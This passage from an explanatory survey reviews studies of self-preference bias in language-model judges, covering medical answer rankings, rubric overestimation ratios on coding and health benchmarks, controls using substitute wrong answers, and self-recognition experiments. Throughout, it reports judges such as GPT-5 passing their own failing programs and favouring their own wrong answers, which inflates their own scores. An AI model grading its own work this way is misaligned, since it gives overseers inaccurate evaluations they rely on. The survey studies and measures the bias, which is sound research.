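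Terra is the clearest case. It gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the other judges gave them about 4.4, yet it ranked them above nearly all others. If its rankings followed its scores, it must have scored most of the other answers even lower.

Opus has a score bias of almost zero and the highest win rate of any judge, 99.4%. The other judges also thought its answers were the best, so most of those wins reflect quality. Its low score bias is weak evidence of fairness, because all the judges together gave its answers about 4.6 out of 5, which left little room to inflate the mark.

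A judge that favors its own answers can still give them a low win rate if they are weak, as the Yi judge did in the row comparison. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the others, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

### Removing the criteria and showing the names

Ansari and colleagues tested whether the bias arose because the five criteria happened to reward a style that each judge shares with its own answers. They had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, without any criteria. The average bias was +1.26, about the same as with the criteria, and the two sets of rankings agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time. Only the smallest effect, that of Qwen 3.8 27B, was no longer distinguishable from zero, and with 100 questions the estimate was less precise.

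In a test on another 200 questions, every answer carried the name of the model that wrote it. The bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 (about 8%), though it should have risen if judges favoured themselves out of something like loyalty. Only Opus's change stayed statistically significant after correction for testing eight judges. Hiding the names is therefore a weak safeguard, since nearly all of the bias is there without them.

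This seems to conflict with an experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which labels mattered a great deal. They took selections of story ideas, half of them made by the judge itself, that the judge had scored almost equally when it didn't know their source. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". Judges' own selections averaged 4.92 out of 7 under the first label and 4.50 under the second. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, and who had actually produced it made no significant difference.

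The two experiments differ in what the judge learns from the label. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own. A judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Terra" above an answer has to connect that name to itself, and the names of well-regarded rivals may sway it too. Judges in the medical test also had eight full answers to compare, whereas a list of ready-made story ideas gives a judge little information besides the label. Labels can cause a bias of their own, but the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured occurs without them.

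The subject of the question made little difference. The average bias ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could be due to chance.

### Simulated consultations

Most medical conversations take more than one question and answer, so the researchers also ran 200 simulated consultations. Each of the eight models played the doctor, with case notes from published teaching material. Mistral Small 3.1, a model from outside the four families, played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four per side, and the judges ranked the doctors after every second turn.

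In conversations, the bias was about half as large as in single answers. It ranged from +0.53 to +0.62 across the four conversation lengths and did not clearly grow or shrink as conversations got longer. Averaged over the four lengths, Sol again had the largest bias (+0.89) and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest (+0.22).

Qwen 3.5 122B is another example of why win rates mislead. The judges' combined rankings placed it first after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. But at every conversation length, it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did.

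Longer answers did better in both parts of the study. Among the single answers, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Length could add to Answer Rank Bias if a judge that writes long answers also ranks them higher than other judges do, but the data don't show how often this happens. Models showed less self-preference on their longer single answers but more on their longer consultations.

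### The missing doctors

Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their blinded physician review, so the only standard in the study is the opinion of the other seven judges. Part of Sol's 2.94-place difference from them could come from better judgment rather than bias.

*The Unreliable Judges* (2026), a medical preprint, offers some evidence against giving model judges that much credit. It compared 71 human experts with six language models as evaluators. The models strongly preferred answers written by AI, although neither the models nor the experts could reliably identify them. The models' scores rose with the length of an answer and the variety of its vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, long answers kept their high scores. The study concerns AI text as a whole, so it can't show which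 of the eight models is the best judge, but it does suggest that a panel of models may share a preference that doctors don't have.

### Passing answers that fail

Rubrics ought to leave less room for taste than rankings do. To find out whether they do, Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge passes criteria that an answer fails. For a judge J and a generator G, the overestimation rate is

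O(J, G) = failed criteria in G's answers that J passes / all failed criteria in G's answers

The overestimation ratio compares the judge's rate for itself with its rate for unrelated models:

ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over generators from other families

A judge with rates of 30% and 20% has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

The researchers tested twelve models from 2025 as both judges and generators: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open model gpt-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5. They started with two benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion, so the reference verdicts are objective.

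IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions about form, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on only 32 instructions that its own answers had failed. As the judge, it marked seven of these as passed.

A ratio close to 1 can also come from very poor judging. Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.03 because it approved almost everything, including 99% of its own failures and 96% of those by unrelated models.

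More reasoning didn't remove the bias. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the IFEval criteria correctly, with a ratio of 0.98. At high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.63.

### A ratio of 20 with 97% accuracy

The largest ratio came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues turned each hidden test into a criterion, which gave 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. The judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its overestimation ratio was 20.

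Both numbers are correct, and they are consistent because GPT-5's own programs rarely failed. They failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. That is 38%, or 20 times its average of 1.9% for unrelated models' failures. But those 128 errors are only 2.3% of its verdicts on its own programs, and an even smaller share of all its verdicts.

The ratio becomes huge because the number on the bottom is tiny. To see how far favouritism shifts a score, one can subtract instead of dividing. At 1.9%, GPT-5 would have passed about six of its 337 failures by mistake. It passed 122 more than that, which adds 2.1 percentage points to its score on the benchmark. The same calculation for other judges puts them in a quite different order:

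| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | +2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | +7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

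Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio of 1.34, but its favouritism adds more than three times as many points to its own score as GPT-5's adds to GPT-5's score. Llama 4 Maverick failed far more tests, so it had more failures that it could mark as passes when judging itself.

Both the ratio and the subtraction ignore correct programs that the judge wrongly fails. Qwen 3 235B seldom passed an incorrect program, yet 35% of its verdicts were wrong, so most of its mistakes must have been rejections of correct code. If it rejected its own correct code less often than other models' correct code, neither measure would show that favouritism.

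GPT-5's ratio might also be high because a strong programmer's bugs are subtle and any judge might miss them. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. Among programs graded with only 50% to 60% accuracy, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, while gpt-oss-120B's dropped to 1.13, which is indistinguishable from no bias. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failing programs between 5 and 12 times as often as the other model's, though the uncertainty is wide because each comparison used a few hundred tests.

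Subtle bugs explain only part of the ratio. The rest need not be favouritism in the ordinary sense, because a model that misreads a problem when it writes the program may misread it the same way when it grades.

### How far it moves scores on health questions

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can provide the reference verdict for it, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. They then subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for each model and corrected for the judge's overall leniency.

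Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high on a 100-point scale. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored itself 1.5 points too high. Five of the twelve judges scored themselves too low, by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

The effect on a ranking depends on how far apart the models are. GPT-5 scored 71 on the reference verdicts and the next best model scored 63, so GPT-5 would have come first with or without its bonus. Gemma 3 4B was tenth of twelve, but with itself as the only judge it would have risen to fifth, level with GPT-5, partly because it also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. The ten-point figure comes from a small, weak judge that few developers would choose for a benchmark. A bonus of four or five points from a strong judge is more worrying, since leading models often differ by less.

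Some of GPT-5's bonus may be deserved, since both Claude judges also rated its answers higher than the reference did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. But the reference understates the bias of some judges because it includes votes from each judge's own family. When Pombal and colleagues left out the judge's own family, GPT-5's overestimation ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

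The bias also depended on the kind of criterion. The researchers fitted a regression to 211,872 verdicts on criteria that a judge could overestimate, looking for features that made overestimation more likely when the judge was grading its own answer. Criteria in conversations about communication had the strongest effect, multiplying the odds by 6.5, but the true factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38. The odds roughly doubled for global health and for emergency referrals (whether the answer sends the patient for urgent care when it should). Negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault, raised the odds by only 8%. The researchers list them among the vulnerable kinds, but their effect is small compared with that of the topic.

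### Comparing formats

Pombal and colleagues also had their open models judge the IFEval answers against the same list of criteria in four formats: one criterion at a time, all criteria at once, a single overall score, and a pairwise comparison. To compare the formats, they measured how often a judge let an answer win or tie when it should have lost, and again divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers.

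Pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than the other formats. Rubrics and overall scores produced about as much as each other, and showing one criterion at a time produced slightly more than showing all of them. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges can more easily spot and favour their own answer when they see two side by side. In *The Comparative Trap*, judges that compared two outputs directly gave more weight to superficial qualities, such as length and an authoritative tone, than judges that saw each output alone. If a judge's own answers have the surface features it likes, direct comparison would strengthen self-preference even if the judge didn't recognise them as its own.

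The format test left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so it is unclear whether the gap is as wide for the strongest judges. Ansari and colleagues also used a comparative format, in which each judge ranked eight answers side by side. Removing the five criteria didn't reduce the bias, but this result is too narrow to support their conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control it. Their criteria were general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges could ignore their own marks when they ranked the answers. A judge can't do that when the score is calculated from its verdicts on specific yes-or-no criteria.

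## How much of the measured bias survives stricter controls?

GPT-5 may have passed its own failing programs because it misread the same problems twice. Sceptics about self-preference argue more broadly that a judge may pick its own answer because that answer is right. When it picks its own wrong answer, it may not be able to tell that the answer is wrong, and might have picked any other model's wrong answer just as often. Researchers can test both claims on questions with known correct answers.

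### When the judge is right to prefer its own answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They are a different team from the one that devised the DBG score. They used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge (MMLU) and short programming problems (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

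To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

justified share = pairs where the judge picks its own answer and is right / pairs where it picks its own answer

harmful rate = pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer / pairs where only the opponent's answer is right

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. They also chose their own answers more often. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in 55% of all mathematics comparisons, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, 97% of Qwen's self-preferences were justified, compared with 76% of Llama's, so the raw rates alone overstate Qwen's bias relative to Llama's.

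The justified share is inflated for strong models, though. A judge that always voted for itself would get a justified share equal to the proportion of pairs in which its own answer was the correct one, which is nearly all pairs when a strong model faces a weak opponent. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B identified the correct mathematics answer in 98.8% of pairs, but it also picked its own answer in every one of the few pairs it had got wrong, so its verdicts were almost indistinguishable from those of a judge that always voted for itself. Against GPT-4o, a harder opponent, Qwen identified the correct answer in 76.4% of pairs and picked its own wrong answers 53.3% of the time.

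### When the judge got the question wrong

The harmful rate is the better measure for this reason. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that it rises with ability, so that stronger models make fewer mistakes but defend them more often. Here are a smaller and a larger judge from each family:

| Judge | Harmful rate, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MMLU | Harmful rate, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
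| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

The trend is clear for Qwen, holds for Llama on MMLU but reverses on code, and is weak or absent for Gemma.

The 86.2% is also based on very few mistakes. It is the unweighted average of seven percentages, one per opponent, and five of them are 100%. A weak opponent rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so its percentage may come from only a few pairs, yet it counts as much as GPT-4o's. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment and found only 20 usable cases for this judge on MATH500. They pooled these cases, used the probability of each vote instead of the verdict, and got 54.1%.

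A harmful rate near 50% is hard to interpret as bias. The judge has already failed to solve the problem, so it may be guessing, and a judge that guesses picks its own wrong answer about half the time.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues start by breaking the usual measure of bias into two parts. Let *A* be the share of pairs that the judge's answers deserve to win. Then

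bias = (1 − *A*) × (votes for itself where it should lose) − *A* × (votes against itself where it should win)

For a judge that guesses at random, this equals 0.5 − *A*, so a weak model that is only guessing looks biased. This may have happened with the smallest Qwen model on the DBG score.

Their control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, works as follows. Take a question on which the judge's answer is wrong and an opponent's is right. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own. Then find other models that also got this question wrong, put one of their answers where the judge's own answer stood, and ask again with the same opponent. If several substitutes are available, average the results. The difference is

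Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own answer, opponent's answer) − average of *s*(*x*, substitute's answer, opponent's answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers listed, and *x* is the question. A judge that is merely confused by the question will be about as confused in both rounds, and Δ will be near zero. A judge that favours its own text will vote for its own wrong answer more than for the substitutes, and Δ will be positive. The researchers average Δ over all *N* such cases and test whether the average is above zero with a paired t-test:

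t = average of Δ / √(variance of Δ / *N*)

They applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering nine datasets, 16 models and 37,448 pairs. In the examples below, the votes for substitutes are the first column of figures minus the excess.

| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for substitutes' wrong answers | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
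| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong mathematics answers about a third of the time. An earlier study would have counted this as bias, but the model voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5 72B, by contrast, gave its own wrong answers on MMLU 19.3 points more than it gave the answers substituted for them.

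The excess was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and significantly positive in 28. Excluding the four combinations that involve news summaries, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the votes that judges had given their own wrong answers. In some cases it removed more than 100%, because the excess fell below zero. Capping these at 100% would only lower the average to about 85%.

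The 90% figure applies to studies that counted every vote a judge cast for its own wrong answer as bias, and so in effect assumed that a fair judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't mean that 90% of all self-preference bias in the literature is illusory.

### The excess grows as the judges improve

Size and bias look quite different once the substitutes are in place. Here are the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions:

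| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges perform close to chance, whether the answer is their own or another model's. Larger judges make fewer errors, so bias seems to disappear in the uncorrected figures as models improve, but a growing share of the remaining errors favours the judge's own answers. On MMLU, the excess in favour of their own answers also grows with size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for the 72B model, and from −12.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

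This would suggest that better judges won't solve the problem. A less worrying explanation is that strong models write more convincing wrong answers. If most of the substitutes come from weaker models, any competent judge might prefer Qwen2.5 72B's wrong answers to theirs, regardless of who wrote them. A weak judge's own wrong answers would be less convincing than the substitutes, which would push its excess below zero.

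### Is the control fair?

Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome, so any two answers that lost to the same opponent count as equally bad. They found that a judge's overall win rate and its substitutes' win rates had a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the pairing is roughly fair on average. To go further, they reran the mathematics, knowledge and coding tests with two narrower sets of substitutes. One set kept only answers that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. The other kept only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. These are the results for five of the eleven judges, averaged over the three tests (the averages differ somewhat from the figures for single datasets above):

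| Judge | Excess, all substitutes | Excess, same wrong final answer | Excess, two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −9.6 | −9.1 | −4.6 |

With substitutes of similar ability, the large positive figures shrink and the negative ones rise, as expected if the quality of the mistakes mattered. Only Qwen2.5 72B still has an excess of about twice its standard error (7.9 against 3.75). The sign of the excess changes for four of the eleven judges, although the researchers say their results hold however the substitutes are chosen. The safest conclusion for most of the judges is that the test can't distinguish a small bias from none.

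Keeping the final answer fixed tests the misreading explanation. If a judge prefers its own response only because it wrongly believes the answer is C, it should rate another model's argument for C just as highly, and the excess preference should disappear. It didn't for the three strongest judges in the table, so their preference also depended on something in their own reasoning or wording.

The control could also remove too much. If a Qwen judge favors the wrong answers of other Qwen models as much as its own, subtracting votes for Qwen substitutes removes family preference along with the confusion. Some substitutes did come from the judge's own family, and when Roytburg and colleagues excluded them, the average excess rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points. So family preference probably isn't hiding a large bias in these data, although an average over all judges could conceal a strong effect in one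 family.

The results on news summaries deserve less weight than the rest. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose between summaries. Both judges voted for their own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for losing summaries from substitute models (Llama, DeepSeek and Hermes). At face value, the judges were biased against themselves. But the reference verdicts on which summary was better came from a GPT-5 model, made by the same developer as the judges. If that model favors GPT writing, it would record a loss for GPT-4 only when GPT-4's summary was clearly worse, while the substitutes would also lose close calls. GPT-4 would then be right to vote for its own losing summaries less often. Nobody has shown that this happened, but reference verdicts from another developer's model would have avoided the doubt.

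Adding an outside judge would control for all of this at once. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer to the substitutes and an outside judge doesn't, the difference can't come from one mistake being more convincing than another. This would be the column comparison from the study by Awuni and colleagues, restricted to questions the judge got wrong.

### Does reasoning first help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the harmful rate fell when judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, a technique called chain of thought. On MATH500, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Versions of these models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning had slightly lower rates, 17.0% and 17.6%, but they are effectively different models judging their own answers.

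Roytburg and colleagues did not see the same drop. Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong mathematics answers 49.7% of the time without reasoning and 46.6% with it. After they subtracted the votes for substitutes, the excess rose with reasoning from 9.4 to 18.9 points for this judge and from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

They conclude that reasoning has an inconsistent effect, and mention a rise on MMLU. That rise was in the uncorrected share of votes for the judge's own wrong answers, which increased for four of the five judges they tested. The excess on MMLU fell for all five with reasoning, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B, for example. Over the three datasets, the excess fell in 11 of 15 comparisons. But the runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of cases (591 and 58 for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU), so they aren't directly comparable. Reasoning seems to help on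 knowledge questions and code, but not for the smaller Qwen judges on mathematics.

### Two findings that point the other way

A model can also favour its own text when it revises. In one experiment, models from four families wrote drafts that had to follow instructions about form, such as those in IFEval. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit would fix it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the author, with its own draft in the conversation, or as a fresh reader of the same draft.

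Models that had written a draft rejected good edits to it 5.1 percentage points less often than fresh readers did (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), whereas favouritism would have made them reject more. The experiment had only 85 comparisons and can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, which is larger than many of the biases measured elsewhere. Its design also cancels out any preference a model has for its own style, because the fresh reader would share that preference. The experiment therefore tests only whether writing the draft makes a model more likely to reject good edits, and it found no sign of that.

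*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) instead examines why model judges agree with one another more than with people. It compared 42 judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. In the part of the study with three human raters per answer, agreement was measured by correlation. On whether the language of an answer was acceptable, the correlation was 0.356 among judges and 0.357 among people, but only 0.207 between judges and people. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and people rose to 0.418, compared with 0.474 among people.

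Self-preference could produce a gap between judges' and people's ratings if judges overrated their own answers and people didn't. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the gap persists after controlling for self-preference, so favouritism doesn't explain it. This is evidence that judges have larger problems than self-preference, but not that they were free of it.

The Indian-language data also weaken part of the sceptical case. On open-ended tasks, the re-run by Roytburg and colleagues uses the same three-model panel as the DBG study to decide which answers are worse. The panel's members agreed with one another fairly well (kappas between 0.60 and 0.68), but judges in the Indian-language data also agreed with one another on matters of taste and still missed what people cared about. The results on mathematics and code don't have this weakness.

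### Why other tests from 2026 still find a bias

The overestimation ratio that Pombal and colleagues use is already a version of the substitute control. Guessing would affect a judge's verdicts on its own failures and other models' failures alike, so it can't explain GPT-5's high ratio.

Guessing can't explain the medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues either. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own an average rank of 1.7. A stronger objection is that the judge may be right to prefer its own answers, which the study can't test because it has no correct answers to check against.

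The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for a judge to prefer one writing style over another, with little in multiple-choice questions and a lot in long medical answers. In the corrected results, the excess was significantly positive for all three judges on translation and all three on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but for only two of eleven on MATH500. That fits a bias that works through style, although translation and TruthfulQA are also the tasks whose reference verdicts came from models.

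The judges also come from different generations. The re-run by Roytburg and colleagues used models released up to 2025, such as Qwen2.5, GPT-4 and Llama 4 Scout, and the excess was largest among the more capable open models. If that trend reflects favouritism, stronger judges from 2026 should show more of it, but they may not if the trend reflects more convincing mistakes.

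## Do judges favour their own text because they recognise it?

In the re-run by Roytburg and colleagues, the strongest open judges still preferred their own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers. One explanation is that a judge recognises its own answer and favours it for that reason. If so, the bias should grow as models get better at recognising their own writing, and disguising the author should remove it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, and most later work on self-recognition responds to their experiments.

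### Two questions about the same summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. XSUM contains BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary written by a person. The other collection contains CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 also summarised them. The researchers gave all the summaries the same punctuation and capitalisation so that formatting wouldn't reveal the author.

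Each model then saw its own summary paired with one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and a separate prompt asked which it preferred. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option and averaged it over both orders, so a model that put 90% on its own summary when it came first and 60% when it came second would score 75%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged between 48% and 54%, close to guessing. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, at 71% on the BBC articles and 91% on the CNN articles. All three models were most accurate at telling their own summaries from those written by people.

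The researchers also showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others in this test. It almost never answered "yes", even to its own summaries, so its ability was visible only in the probability it gave that answer, which was somewhat higher for its own text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say they had written every summary.

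### Training a model to recognise itself

If recognition causes preference, improving recognition should strengthen preference. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the correct author as the answer, and tested them on the other 500. They report that both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time.

The detailed scores support this for GPT-3.5, which reached 90% on BBC articles and 96% on CNN articles after training on the same collection. Llama 2 never scored above 79% after this training, and it scored 45% on the BBC articles it had trained for. Some of its figures also contradict each other. A version trained to answer "1" every time has a recognition score of 95% on the CNN articles, yet in a separate count it changed its choice when the order changed in about 98% of those pairs. A pair where the choice changes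 can't score above 75%, so one of the two figures must be wrong, and only the GPT-3.5 results are worth weighing.

Across all the fine-tuned versions, the models' preference for their own text rose linearly with their ability to recognise it. This is the researchers' main evidence, and they argued against several other explanations for it.

### Does the line show cause and effect?

Fine-tuning might change a model in ways that have nothing to do with recognition. To check, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These are the scores for GPT-3.5 on the CNN articles:

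| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Picks its own summary when asked which it wrote | Picks its own summary when asked which it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48% | 43% |
| Recognise its own CNN summaries | 96% | 97% |
| Recognise its own BBC summaries | 74% | 75% |
| Pick the more readable CNN summary | 62% | 63% |
| Pick the longer CNN summary | 17% | 19% |
| Pick the CNN summary with more vowels | 18% | 17% |

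The control models fall on the same line as the others. The researchers count this in favour of their hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that a fine-tuned model keeps answering the question it was trained on, whatever the prompt asks. Every training prompt showed two summaries and called for a reply of "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may still do so when asked which one it wrote or prefers. If GPT-3.5's summaries were usually the shorter ones, it would then reject its own text about equally often in both columns. Training on vowels would have the same effect, because longer texts contain more vowels. Likewise, a model trained to find its own summary may pick it again when asked which one it prefers.

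This can't explain the link that existed before fine-tuning, when GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries of BBC articles that it thought it had written (rank correlation 0.41). But a model that picked the better summary both when asked which it preferred and when asked which it had written would also produce that correlation.

The researchers tested one form of this possibility, that fine-tuning made the models write better summaries, which they then found easier to recognise. They had judges compare summaries written before and after fine-tuning. Excluding runs with garbled output, the new summaries scored 46%, slightly worse than the old ones, so better writing didn't cause the improved recognition. The test doesn't cover the case where a model judges one of two existing summaries to be better and concludes that it wrote that one.

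Finally, they labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two labels swapped. The table gives the average preference for the judge's own summary.

| Judge and articles | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BBC | 71% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4, CNN | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, BBC | 58% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 43% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 2, BBC | 51% | 82% | 83% |
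| Llama 2, CNN | 51% | 97% | 97% |

On the BBC articles, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference, so the label mattered more than the text. On the longer CNN summaries, the labels barely mattered. Llama 2 became far more likely to choose its own summary when the summaries were labelled, whether or not the labels were correct.

But a judge that follows a label hasn't recognised its own text. The labels also named real models, which have reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial judges gave higher scores to text labelled as Claude's and lower scores to text labelled as Gemini's. As a result, Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to mark itself down. GPT-4 may likewise have preferred text labelled as GPT-4's because of the model's reputation.

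Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support a causal link but don't prove it, and that proof would need tools for inspecting models that didn't exist yet. They also argue that some failed controls wouldn't count against them. If a model recognises its text by its length, for example, then length is part of how recognition works, and training on length ought to change both the self-recognition and self-preference scores. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute with experiments of this kind.

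### Can models recognise their own text at all?

Results on other tests vary widely. In *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on fables. GPT-4 was right less than half the time and did worse than GPT-3.5, although it did better than GPT-3.5 on news summaries. Laine and colleagues (2024) had models continue a passage and then tell their continuation from the real one. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some models did clearly better than chance, but the results were mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that success also depended on the prompt.

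In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea of bank security questions. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions intended to help them recognise their own answers. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

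To compare these formats, the researchers assumed that a model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score for its own answer has mean *X* instead. With two answers,

accuracy = Φ(*X* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *X* is 0, the model is guessing and accuracy is 50%. If *X* is 1, accuracy is 76% with two answers and about 49% with five, where guessing would give 20%. A negative *X* means that the model tends to credit itself with someone else's answer.

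Several models had a negative *X*. When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model with no self-recognition should be near 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically identifying the stronger model's answers as its own. With GPT-4 as the main exception, the models' choices followed a ranking much like that of public leaderboards. The overall pattern was the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

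This could also explain the original correlation. When asked to find its own text, a model may try to choose the best text, so strong models appear to recognise themselves and weak ones don't. Some models identified their own answers to particular questions with more than 90% accuracy, but often because those answers had a telltale opening, refusal or format.

### The newer models

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, among them GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read every text and said whether it had written it.

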